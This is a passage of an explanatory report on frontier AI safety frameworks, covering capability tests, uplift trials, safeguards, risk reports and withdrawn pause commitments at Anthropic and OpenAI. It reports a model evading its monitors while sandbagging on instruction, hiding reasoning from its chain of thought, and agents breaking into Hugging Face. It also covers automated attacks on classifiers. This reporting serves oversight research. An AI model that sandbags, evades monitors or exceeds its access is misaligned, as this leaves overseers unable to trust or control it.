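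Staff then write up the findings, colleagues comment on them, and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination. Anthropic said it was hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview had reached the threshold for known weapons, and it applied strong safeguards. It decided that the model fell below the threshold for new weapons, but this decision depended on how it interpreted its own policy. It acknowledged that on a very literal reading, this model and many others already gave "significant help" to the people the threshold described. Anthropic said it had meant a much larger change, like having constant access to a world-leading expert, and it revised the wording of that threshold in May.

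### Ruling a capability out

Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 distinguishes rule-out tests, which aim to show that a model is below a threshold, from rule-in tests, which aim to show that it has crossed one. Most of the company's tests were rule-out tests because these are easier to run. To show that a model is dangerous, testers need to see it succeed consistently at something close to the real task, which usually requires a trial with human volunteers.

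When a model does too well on a rule-out test, the developer can look for better evidence or act as if the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic did the second with Claude Opus 4. OpenAI did some of both with Astra. After announcing in August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability, it delayed parts of the model's development while it strengthened safeguards and ran more tests. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra was at that level.

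Treating a model as if it had crossed a threshold also saves work later. Once the safeguards are in place, Anthropic may spend less time determining whether the next model has crossed the same threshold, since the answer would change little.

A model that fails every attempt at a task in testing may still be able to do it. If its true success rate is p, the probability of 30 independent failures in a row is (1 − p)^30. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 0.095. After 30 failures, then, the true success rate could still be as high as 9.5%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a criminal who made 30 attempts with the model would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

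Testers would need 299 failures and no successes to bring the upper limit down to 1%. This could cost roughly $300,000 for a single task at the budget Anthropic set in 2023, which was about $1,000 per attempt. Anthropic's policy allowed only ten attempts at each task, and a model that succeeds one time in ten would fail all of them about 35% of the time (0.9^10).

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. If one missing tool caused all 30 failures, they provide little more evidence than a single failure, and a criminal who supplied the tool might succeed on the first attempt.

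### When to test

Anthropic's 2023 schedule called for tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months. It included a sixfold safety buffer, so effective compute could grow a further 1.5-fold while staff completed the tests. To build the buffer, Anthropic had to know how a model with a sixth of a dangerous model's effective compute would score, before anyone had built the dangerous model. A year later, the company admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer, and that it could not confidently predict the buffer with its techniques. It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It considered the risk minimal as long as abilities improved smoothly with scale, but thought it might need numerical predictions in future.

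A model tested partway through training may also do worse than its effective compute would suggest, because it has not yet gone through the later stages of fine-tuning. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from work done after the initial training, and from letting models use more computing power when they answer. Anthropic had proposed to track effective compute by measures such as how well a model predicts text, which could miss much of this improvement.

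The three-month rule was also hard to keep. Anthropic finished one round three days late, said the extra time had made the tests better, and lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed elicitation. Under its 2026 policy, it publishes regular risk reports covering all its models. If it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than those in the last report, it must also publicly discuss how that model changes the assessment. This is easier to follow than the old schedule, but the company decides what counts as significant.

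### An uplift trial in full

A quiz shows what a model knows, but not whether a person could use that knowledge. Anthropic therefore runs human uplift trials, which compare people using a model with people using the most accessible alternative, the internet. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only Anthropic, out of seven developers, with such a trial.

To evaluate Claude Opus 4, Anthropic recruited outside participants through two contractors and put them in groups of 8 to 10. They had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. The other groups also had a Claude model without safeguards, with research tools and extended reasoning. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

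Anthropic had decided in advance that the risk would stay acceptable if the model multiplied people's performance by 2.8 or less, and that a multiple of 5 or more would mean significant additional risk. The control group averaged 25%, compared with 63% for the group with Claude Opus 4 and 42% for a group with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic calculated that Opus 4 multiplied performance by 2.53 and Sonnet 4 by 1.70. The figure for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had been 1.53 under the same rubric. Every participant made at least one error that would have ruined the plan.

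Claude Opus 4 was therefore below the lower limit, but Anthropic considered the result too close to rule out dangerous ability. This caution was reasonable because the groups were small. Anthropic gave a margin of 13 percentage points on both averages used for Opus 4, and if the control group's true average had been 22% instead of 25%, the uplift would have been about 2.9. Deloitte's specialists had also found that the model substantially increased the risk at certain stages of acquiring a weapon. Anthropic released Opus 4 with its stricter ASL-3 safeguards and Sonnet 4 with the ordinary ones.

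The trial's main measure could never have shown that a model was above the upper limit. The control group scored 25%, so even perfect plans from everyone with the model would have produced an uplift of only 4. The trial could therefore only clear a model or leave the question open.

### Uplift trials in 2026

Two studies published in February 2026 suggest that how much a language model helps people depends heavily on the task. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices answered difficult biology questions and did computational tasks, either with language models or with the internet alone. Access to models raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The study describes novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and their accuracy was about three and a half times as high.

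*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested in a real laboratory whether language models help novices do biology experiments. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its known genetic sequence. Half could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters, and the other half had only the internet. Participants received no instructions for the experiments and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

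Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). Too few people in either group succeeded to show whether the models helped. The main result is compatible with people with models succeeding at anywhere from a quarter of the control group's rate to more than two and a half times that rate. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks, they estimated that a model made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

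The models helped most with growing cells, where participants could follow step-by-step instructions. For a DNA assembly task, the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

In a trial of Mythos Preview with more skilled participants, Anthropic gave biologists with PhDs but no weapons experience 16 hours to write a full protocol for recovering a difficult virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked 18 points at which an error would guarantee failure. Twelve people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 such errors, and ten using Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. Mythos Preview averaged 4.0 in five runs as an agent without a human participant. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable.

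An earlier group using the older Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 errors, fewer than the group using Opus 4.6. The earlier group had four days to complete its 16 hours, while the later groups had three. With only about ten people in a group, differences in conditions or participants can easily outweigh the difference between two models.

### Testing Astra for cyberattack

Cyber tests can come closer to the real task, because a tester can run an attack against actual software on an isolated machine. Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a benchmark of attacks on known flaws, but information about those flaws was already public and the model might have learned it in training. OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. On this version, Astra took control much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol while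 generating far less text. It also found and used two previously unreported flaws, which the test did not require.

In the expert-led tests, Astra broke into one well-protected browser and one operating system. OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to "many" such systems, so the company still had to judge whether success against these two showed an ability to attack many.

The outside evaluator Irregular reached a slightly different result. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. The two findings do not necessarily conflict, since "hardened" can mean different things and the testers chose different targets. They show that a model's grade can depend on the choice of targets.

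### Why a reassuring result can mislead

Tests become less informative as models approach the maximum score. Astra scored 100% in two of Irregular's three categories of individual challenges, so the challenges in those categories can't distinguish it from a stronger model. Anthropic left several tests out of the Mythos Preview report that Claude Opus 4.5 had already saturated, meaning that it had scored near the maximum. By August 2026 the company had the same problem with its tests of automated AI research. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it was less confident about an unreleased model than in earlier assessments because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities."

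Poor elicitation has persisted even at companies that try to avoid it. In 2024 Anthropic found that some of its tests had omitted basic techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It thought the effect was probably small. In 2026 it disclosed that, late in its testing of Mythos Preview, it had discovered oversights that put it at risk of underestimating the model. Anthropic later found that even the helpful-only version of a newer model, Mythos 5.1, sometimes refused or did poorly on a small fraction of the dangerous biology tasks, but it believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

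A test can overstate or understate the real danger. A written plan leaves out the laboratory work, which Hong and colleagues found few novices could complete, so a good plan may exaggerate the danger. But a real attacker could continue for much longer than two days, so a test may also understate it. Ho and Berg (2025) examined this problem in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* after the release of Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had said it was unsure how uplift in a trial translated into uplift in the world. The experts it surveyed generally agreed that hands-on skill matters, but some thought people overstate it as a barrier.

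A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Researchers can look for signs of this in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the term "metagaming" for reasoning about how the model will be graded or monitored. Such reasoning can be harmless, so OpenAI separately counts cases in which the model acts on it in a way that undermines the result's meaning. Both measures cover only what the model writes down. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

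Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, is a particular problem for rule-out tests because failure on them counts as evidence of safety. When OpenAI instructed Astra to sandbag and evade its monitors, the monitors did not catch it. Astra is also better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to write incriminating things there. These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so they don't show that Astra sandbags on its own initiative. They do mean that a clean chain of thought is weak evidence that a model performed as well as it could, and OpenAI has concluded that it needs other ways to audit its models.

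Developers also have little time to run evaluations. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after first announcing that the model might be Critical. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues took eight weeks, and they published the results six months after it ended, by which time newer models had replaced the ones they tested. Developers therefore start testing before a model is finished. The Claude Sonnet 4 trial, like the Mythos Preview trials, used an earlier snapshot, which Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the final model. Anthropic now skips uplift trials for some models that do not advance the frontier.

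### From scores to arguments

As tests have become less conclusive, developers have begun to write structured arguments for safety, often called safety cases. The developer states a conclusion (for example, that the risk of sabotage by its models is very low), divides it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. The evidence can include safeguards and the model's usual behavior as well as test scores, so the argument can succeed even if the model has dangerous abilities.

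*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), a trial exercise covering the company's deployed models, argued that there was a very low, but not fully negligible, risk that the models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with one review by its own staff and another by METR. In February 2026 it issued its first full risk report, with appendices on monitoring and the security of model weights.

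An argument of this kind is easier to criticise than a score, because a reader can dispute a particular claim. METR (2026) reviewed the part of the February report on automated research, then wrote a second review covering changes it expected Anthropic to make. But some of the evidence is not public. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages that Anthropic had removed from the published version, and on Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions.

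Doubts accumulate in a long argument. If a conclusion depends on four independent claims and the developer is 95% sure of each, it should be only about 81% sure that all four are true (0.95^4). In contrast, adding separate safeguards can increase confidence because an attacker has to get past every one, but only if the same trick doesn't defeat several at once.

Many of the claims also depend on judgement. Mythos Preview improved on earlier models by more than expected from the previous trend, which could have meant that AI was speeding up AI research. Anthropic attributed the jump to other causes and decided that the model was below its threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. Because the concrete tests were saturated, it had to rely on performance trends, which it called very noisy, and on staff impressions of the model, which it called inherently subjective.

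Biological risk has also become harder to judge. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell below its threshold for new weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, citing the model's weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement, and mistakes that only an expert would catch.

One of its own exercises gives some reason for doubt. Five biologists, each paired with a specialist in using language models, had 16 hours to design a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists were experts in plant disease. Their teams scored slightly higher overall, but the graders could not reliably identify their plans, and the best team without such an expert beat one of the expert teams on every measure. The threshold concerns whether a model can replace scarce experts, and the model came close to doing so in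 this exercise, though the task was defensive and there were only five teams.

Anthropic gave more weight to the specialists who had tried to plan attacks with the model. MCNAIR, in an independent review of the decision, objected that there may have been fewer than ten of them, with only three assessing chemical weapons. Two of those three gave the model a 3 on Anthropic's scale, meaning its help was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist's, and the third gave it a 0. If a fourth expert had also given it a 0, the median would have fallen from 3 to 1.5.

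## What developers do when a threshold is crossed

Anthropic and OpenAI provide the best-documented cases of a developer acting on a threshold. Usually the company could not show that a model was safely below the threshold, so it added safeguards and released the model. With Astra, OpenAI also held back part of the model's development. The table lists the main cases.

| Date | Model | Threshold | Finding | Response |
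|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | Help with known chemical and biological weapons | Could not rule it out | Release with ASL-3 safeguards |
| July 2025 | OpenAI's ChatGPT agent | High, biology and chemistry | Treated as High | Release with stronger safeguards |
| February 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex | High, cyberattack | Treated as High | Release with cyber safeguards |
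| April 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | Help with known chemical and biological weapons | Uncertain | Strong safeguards, and access for selected partners only |
| September 2026 | OpenAI's Astra | Critical, cyberattack | Met | Delays, stricter security, limited access to its cyber abilities |
| November 2026 | No single model (Anthropic) | Automated AI research | Met on expected progress | Implications still under evaluation |

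### Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards

Anthropic's trial with volunteers did not settle whether Claude Opus 4 could give dangerous help with known weapons, so in May 2025 the company released the model with its ASL-3 safeguards, which it had not used before. Anthropic later described the burden on its operations as reasonable, and it has kept the safeguards in place for relevant models.

Anthropic had published a non-binding plan for these safeguards in October 2024:

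- Access limits: most users get the standard filters. A partner with a good reason to work without some of them, such as a safety tester, can ask for looser ones. Anthropic then checks whether the partner is trustworthy and the work beneficial.
- Filters: separate AI models called classifiers check requests and answers for dangerous content. They update their score while the model is still writing, so they don't have to wait for the full answer. Slower checks run afterwards, in which a cheap model scans conversations and passes anything suspicious to a stronger one.
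- Protection of weights: no employee has standing access to the weights. Someone who needs them must give a reason, get a colleague's approval and confirm the request with a hardware device, and the access is temporary. Company computers run only approved software, and fake copies of the weights serve as traps for intruders.

When someone finds a jailbreak, staff retrain the classifiers to recognise it. If they can't do so immediately, they can adjust the model's instructions in the meantime.

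Anthropic narrowed the security standard on 14 May 2025, about a week before it activated the safeguards. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state, and it now excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic reasoned that the danger from known weapons comes from large numbers of people using a model without filters, and that a jailbreak is more likely than a theft to cause this. This is plausible, but a single employee who stole and published the weights would have the same effect.

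The filters need constant repair. Between April and September 2026, Anthropic offered outsiders rewards for getting past its biological weapons classifiers. It then had an automated attack system try the same eight questions against three generations of classifiers. Anthropic reports that the system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 contests and tied the other. The system needed one or two days, while the human contests had run for weeks or months. Anthropic can now find weaknesses sooner, but an attacker who built a similar system could too.

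### OpenAI's High ratings

OpenAI took much the same approach. In June 2025, as its models approached the High threshold in biology, OpenAI described how it would strengthen safeguards, extend testing and work with outside experts. The next month it treated ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks, as its first High model in biology. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the safeguards as a precaution.

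In February 2026 OpenAI treated a model as High for cyberattack for the first time. It trains such models to refuse harmful requests, runs classifiers on their conversations, and investigates suspicious use afterwards. For GPT-5.6 it added classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity instead of its text.

Acting on suspicion protects the public sooner than waiting for proof, but it makes it harder to persuade others to act. Anthropic had hoped that evidence of a model crossing a threshold would lead governments and other companies to act too. But it was often unsure whether a model had crossed one, and it concedes that this left it with a weak case for asking others to act.

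### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic made Claude Mythos Preview available only to selected partners, for defensive work on software security. The company was worried mainly about the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws.

Anthropic's policy did not require this caution. The policy has no threshold for cyberattack. Anthropic thought the model might have reached the threshold for known weapons, but that threshold calls only for ASL-3 safeguards, which the company had already used on models open to the public. If Anthropic had decided otherwise, outsiders would have had no written commitment to hold it to.

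By August, Anthropic had a stronger model, known only as Model 2, and Axios reported that the company had no plan to release it. Keeping a model in-house prevents misuse by customers, but not theft or harm the model causes while staff use it.

### Astra and the pauses at OpenAI

Two separate events led OpenAI to pause work in the summer of 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited form of code execution fairly quickly, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. Separately, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, which halted some of Astra's training.

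The capability threshold led to further pauses. On the night of 6 August OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, and announced this the next day. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development, so the company introduced stricter controls, including isolated test environments, limits on network access and stronger encryption of the weights. It also paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company planned to slow development until the right safeguards were in place. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this may be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns.

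On 18 August a significant number of Astra's training and evaluation jobs were still on hold. OpenAI was moving safety research to the more secure systems first. It restarted its largest reinforcement learning run on 28 August, rated Astra Critical on 1 September, and released it two days later. It was still holding back some smaller experimental training runs when it announced the rating.

Much of the delay went into monitoring. Classifiers now check every token (a word or part of a word) that a model generates during monitored work. They pass possible problems to slower, more capable AI investigators, which look for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to stop the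 activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models.

OpenAI planned to release Astra's most advanced cyber abilities first to a small group of testers, and then to members of Daybreak Blue, its programme for defensive security work. It trained the model to refuse other users more reliably. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other filters have to catch the requests that the model doesn't refuse. OpenAI also warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to security.

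The Astra case is the best evidence so far that a framework can slow a developer down. OpenAI reports great cost and delays to its research, and the rule it followed had been in its framework for more than a year. But the two-week training pause came after a break-in, not a test result. OpenAI also wrote the new security requirements itself and decided when it had met them.

### Anthropic's automated-research threshold

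On 10 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed in an amended prospectus, a document for investors, that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) found no separate announcement and compared three versions of the prospectus.

In the version of 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Eight days later Anthropic wrote that it had met the threshold, and deleted a sentence stating that it had not designated any current model as exceeding it.

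Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress. In the 9 November system card for Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, it judged that the model itself had not met the threshold, but called this assessment uncertain. The decision and this judgment are compatible because Anthropic can meet the threshold by expecting the pace of AI progress to double, even if no existing model could replace its researchers.

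Outsiders can't check the forecast behind this decision. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. METR, which had seen much of the confidential data, already thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July, according to its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is missing most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic removed it, saying that it could help other developers go faster.

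Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. It plans to run research projects on extreme security and to keep central records of all its critical AI development. AI systems would search these records for threats, including suspicious behavior by staff or other AI systems. Anthropic also plans to regularly assess its models' alignment and to get outside review of its risk reports.

Anthropic recommends much more than this for the industry. At this threshold, it thinks a developer should make a strong argument that even a malicious insider with full access could not get significant help in causing a catastrophe. That would probably require controls on everyone in the company, including the chief executive. The developer should also consider whether its AI systems have manipulated the evidence about their own safety, since those systems may by then be doing much of the research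 behind it. Anthropic does not promise to meet these standards alone. In the November prospectus, it wrote that it was still evaluating the implications of having met the threshold, and on 2 December it still listed the July version of its policy as current.

### The withdrawn pause commitment

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy contained a stronger promise, which the company described as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends to all of them.

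Its main reason is a collective action problem. If several companies are building similarly dangerous models and only the most careful one stops, most of the danger remains because the others continue. The careful company also falls behind and can no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic argues that the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the world could end up less safe than if nobody had paused.

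Whether this argument is right depends on how rivals and governments would respond to a pause, which nobody knows. A costly pause by a leading developer might convince governments that the danger was real. Every developer can also make the same argument, and if they all accept it, none will pause.

Anthropic also had a practical reason. It had left the safeguards for its higher safety levels largely undefined, and came to think that some might be impossible for one company to achieve. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security able to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic considered defining the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but decided this would undermine the policy's purpose. It had also expected governments to act by the time its models became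 this capable, but they had moved more slowly than it hoped.

The promise had included an exception for extreme emergencies since 2023. According to GovAI, Anthropic widened this exception in the second version of its policy, from October 2024. Anthropic could then lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. If it did so, it would press the US government to regulate.

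Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, defended it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that Anthropic had always warned in the policy that it might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But he acknowledged that people could easily have thought the company had bound itself to pause, and he held Anthropic responsible for that impression.

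The exception is only a partial defence against the charge that Anthropic broke its promise. It allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards when a particular rival was passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic instead withdrew the general promise before that situation arose. Months later, in July 2026, it wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". Anyone who had relied on the promise had reason to feel misled, even if they accepted the argument for changing it.

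GovAI reacted negatively at first to Anthropic dropping its promise to pause, but became more positive on closer reading. It had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, so it thought the change gave up less than it seemed to. GovAI compared three options. Anthropic could keep the promise and fall behind if it had to pause. It could keep the promise and use the exception, which would tempt it to play down the extra risk. The third option, which GovAI preferred, was to drop the promise and explain why.

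GovAI still saw a loss in the change. If Anthropic had broken its promise by releasing a model without adequate safeguards, it would have faced intense public criticism and perhaps government intervention. A report in which the company admits to unacceptable risk and then justifies the release will not provoke the same reaction. GovAI also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without offering anything in return. It thought that Anthropic could have promised more unilaterally, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals, and that Anthropic's own argument obliged the company to campaign harder for regulation.

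In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic had almost no meaningful commitments left about releasing models, because it promises to make a good argument for safety and then judges that argument itself.

Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it can still choose to pause, and it now writes that it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer, even when its policy does not require a pause. Version 3.0 of the policy also keeps the existing ASL-3 protections as a firm commitment. The rewrite mainly affected the safeguards for models more capable than those of early 2026.

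### Risk reports and the roadmap

To make up for the lost promise, Anthropic introduced two public documents. One is a risk report, which it publishes every three to six months. Unlike a system card, which describes one model, a risk report covers all the company's released models and any unreleased ones that pose significantly greater risks. The unreleased models include any that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic finds between reports that an unreleased model poses significantly greater risks, it must publish an analysis within 30 days.

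Each report must estimate the risk that remains after safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it. Anthropic must say when it considers the risk high, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. Its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer normally approve the report. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it. In that case, Anthropic must also describe how its safeguards compare with those of its competitors and what it has done to encourage regulation.

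Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how detailed these documents can be. Its argument about misaligned models rests on eight main claims, one of which is that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. A section on limitations covers ways the argument could fail, for instance if the models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. The company also had Claude review the assessment.

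The public version of Anthropic's report leaves out confidential material. Anthropic used to share the complete report with all staff who had normal security clearance. Since July 2026, it has promised to share it with at least 200 employees, who can object if they think the public version is misleading. GovAI thinks the reports add significant value, particularly on unreleased models, but notes that Anthropic still largely judges itself.

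Anthropic's other new document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals with target dates. The company does not treat them as binding, but it reports publicly on whether it has met them. It hopes that publishing a deadline will put pressure on its own teams, as the ASL-3 requirements did. By 19 October 2026 the results were mixed:

- It finished its automated system for attacking its own filters more than two months early.
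- It delayed part of its research on extreme security from May to September, because it moved staff to more general security improvements. It then counted the work as broadly achieved, although it had built prototypes without the physical security to match.
- It retired its goal on alignment. Anthropic had checked samples of its training data against Claude's constitution, the document that describes how the model should behave, and found nothing that its existing reviews had missed. It also admitted that it had not tested its arguments about alignment as extensively as it had intended.
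- It had until 1 January 2027 to bring in the central records and monitoring of AI development.

Anthropic expected to have met most of its goals by the time its systems could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, which it thought might happen as soon as early 2027. It has since retired an alignment goal and has not replaced it. Three weeks after retiring it, and seven weeks before the deadline for the central records, Anthropic determined that it had met the automated-research threshold. Because that decision was based on expected progress, Anthropic may still finish some of the work before the models it is worried about exist.

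Mowshowitz considered the reports, the roadmap and the approvals required for major advances the most important parts of the new policy. Their value depends on someone acting on bad news, and Anthropic's leaders could still decide to continue if a report disclosed an unacceptable risk.

### What the frameworks say about competitors

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all allow for the possibility that a rival will be less careful, but in different ways. Anthropic's policy describes three situations:

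- Anthropic has a clear lead with a model that is past the automated-research threshold or about to reach it. It will delay until it can make a strong case for safety, but the promise lapses if it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- Every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards. Anthropic will match or exceed their overall protection, and delay if it needs to.
- A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. It will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

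Anthropic therefore does not commit to delaying when it is in a close race with at least one careless rival. Its collective-action argument is about this situation, which is probably also the one in which a shared pause would be most valuable.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to relax its requirements if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. The last condition prevents OpenAI from copying the least careful company, but safeguards could still decline gradually if several developers each stayed slightly ahead of the worst.

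Google DeepMind's clause is broader. In its 2025 framework, the company describes some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they do society little good unless every relevant developer adopts them. It adds that its own use of the framework's protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. Unlike OpenAI, it does not promise to confirm that a rival has lower standards or to keep its own standards higher than that rival's.

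OpenAI's clause is the most demanding of the three on paper, since the company has to justify each exception. OpenAI did not use the clause when it delayed Astra, although it faced the same competition as Anthropic. But that delay lasted only weeks, so it is weak evidence of whether OpenAI would accept one that made it lose its position in the market.

### Proposals for shared limits

If stopping alone would put a company at too great a disadvantage, several companies could slow down together. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out a plan for this in November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He still rejects a complete pause because he thinks it is infeasible, would delay large benefits and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. But he believes that developers now need to move slowly enough to get through the most dangerous period safely.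 He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he does not say what evidence would persuade it.

Amodei had proposed three steps in an earlier essay. Companies would give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, democratic governments and industry would jointly govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek safety agreements with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

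In the November essay he outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and control over the pace of the most advanced development. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems, which then do the same. Most safety frameworks deal with what a particular model can do. Speed limits would address the problem of models arriving too quickly for anyone to understand or regulate them, even though each one seems acceptable.

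Amodei also believes that companies can influence one another without a law. When people join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

OpenAI made its own proposal on 30 November. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

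They needed a measure that every company could calculate, and suggested perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. The idea came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. If a model always gave the correct next token a probability of one in ten, its perplexity would be 10. At one in five, it would be 5, so a lower number means better prediction. The measure is attractive because companies can compute it from a fixed set of texts, without judging whether a model matches a written description of some danger.

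Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures on the measure and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Such training can make a model much better at long tasks without making it any better at predicting ordinary text, so a company could stay within the limit while its models grew more dangerous.

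An agreement between companies would also need a way to check that each was keeping to it, or the most careful would again have reason to fear falling behind. Amodei's plan relies on embedded evaluators and the law for these checks. Anthropic has set itself a deadline of 15 January 2027 to publish a policy framework for controlling the pace of AI development or explain why it has decided not to.

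## Testing by governments and independent evaluators

Amodei's plan relies on embedded evaluators because developers otherwise judge their own models. Outsiders have tested unreleased frontier models since 2022, but usually only when a developer gave them access. The developer's terms largely determine what they can learn and what they can tell the public.

### The British and American institutes

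The British government set up a taskforce on frontier AI in 2023 with £100 million and turned it into the AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley summit that November. The United States announced its own AI Safety Institute the same week, as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal technical standards agency.

Several leading developers agreed at Bletchley that governments could test their models before release. Access came slowly, and Politico reported in April 2024 that only Google DeepMind had given the British institute some form of early access. That August, the American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release.

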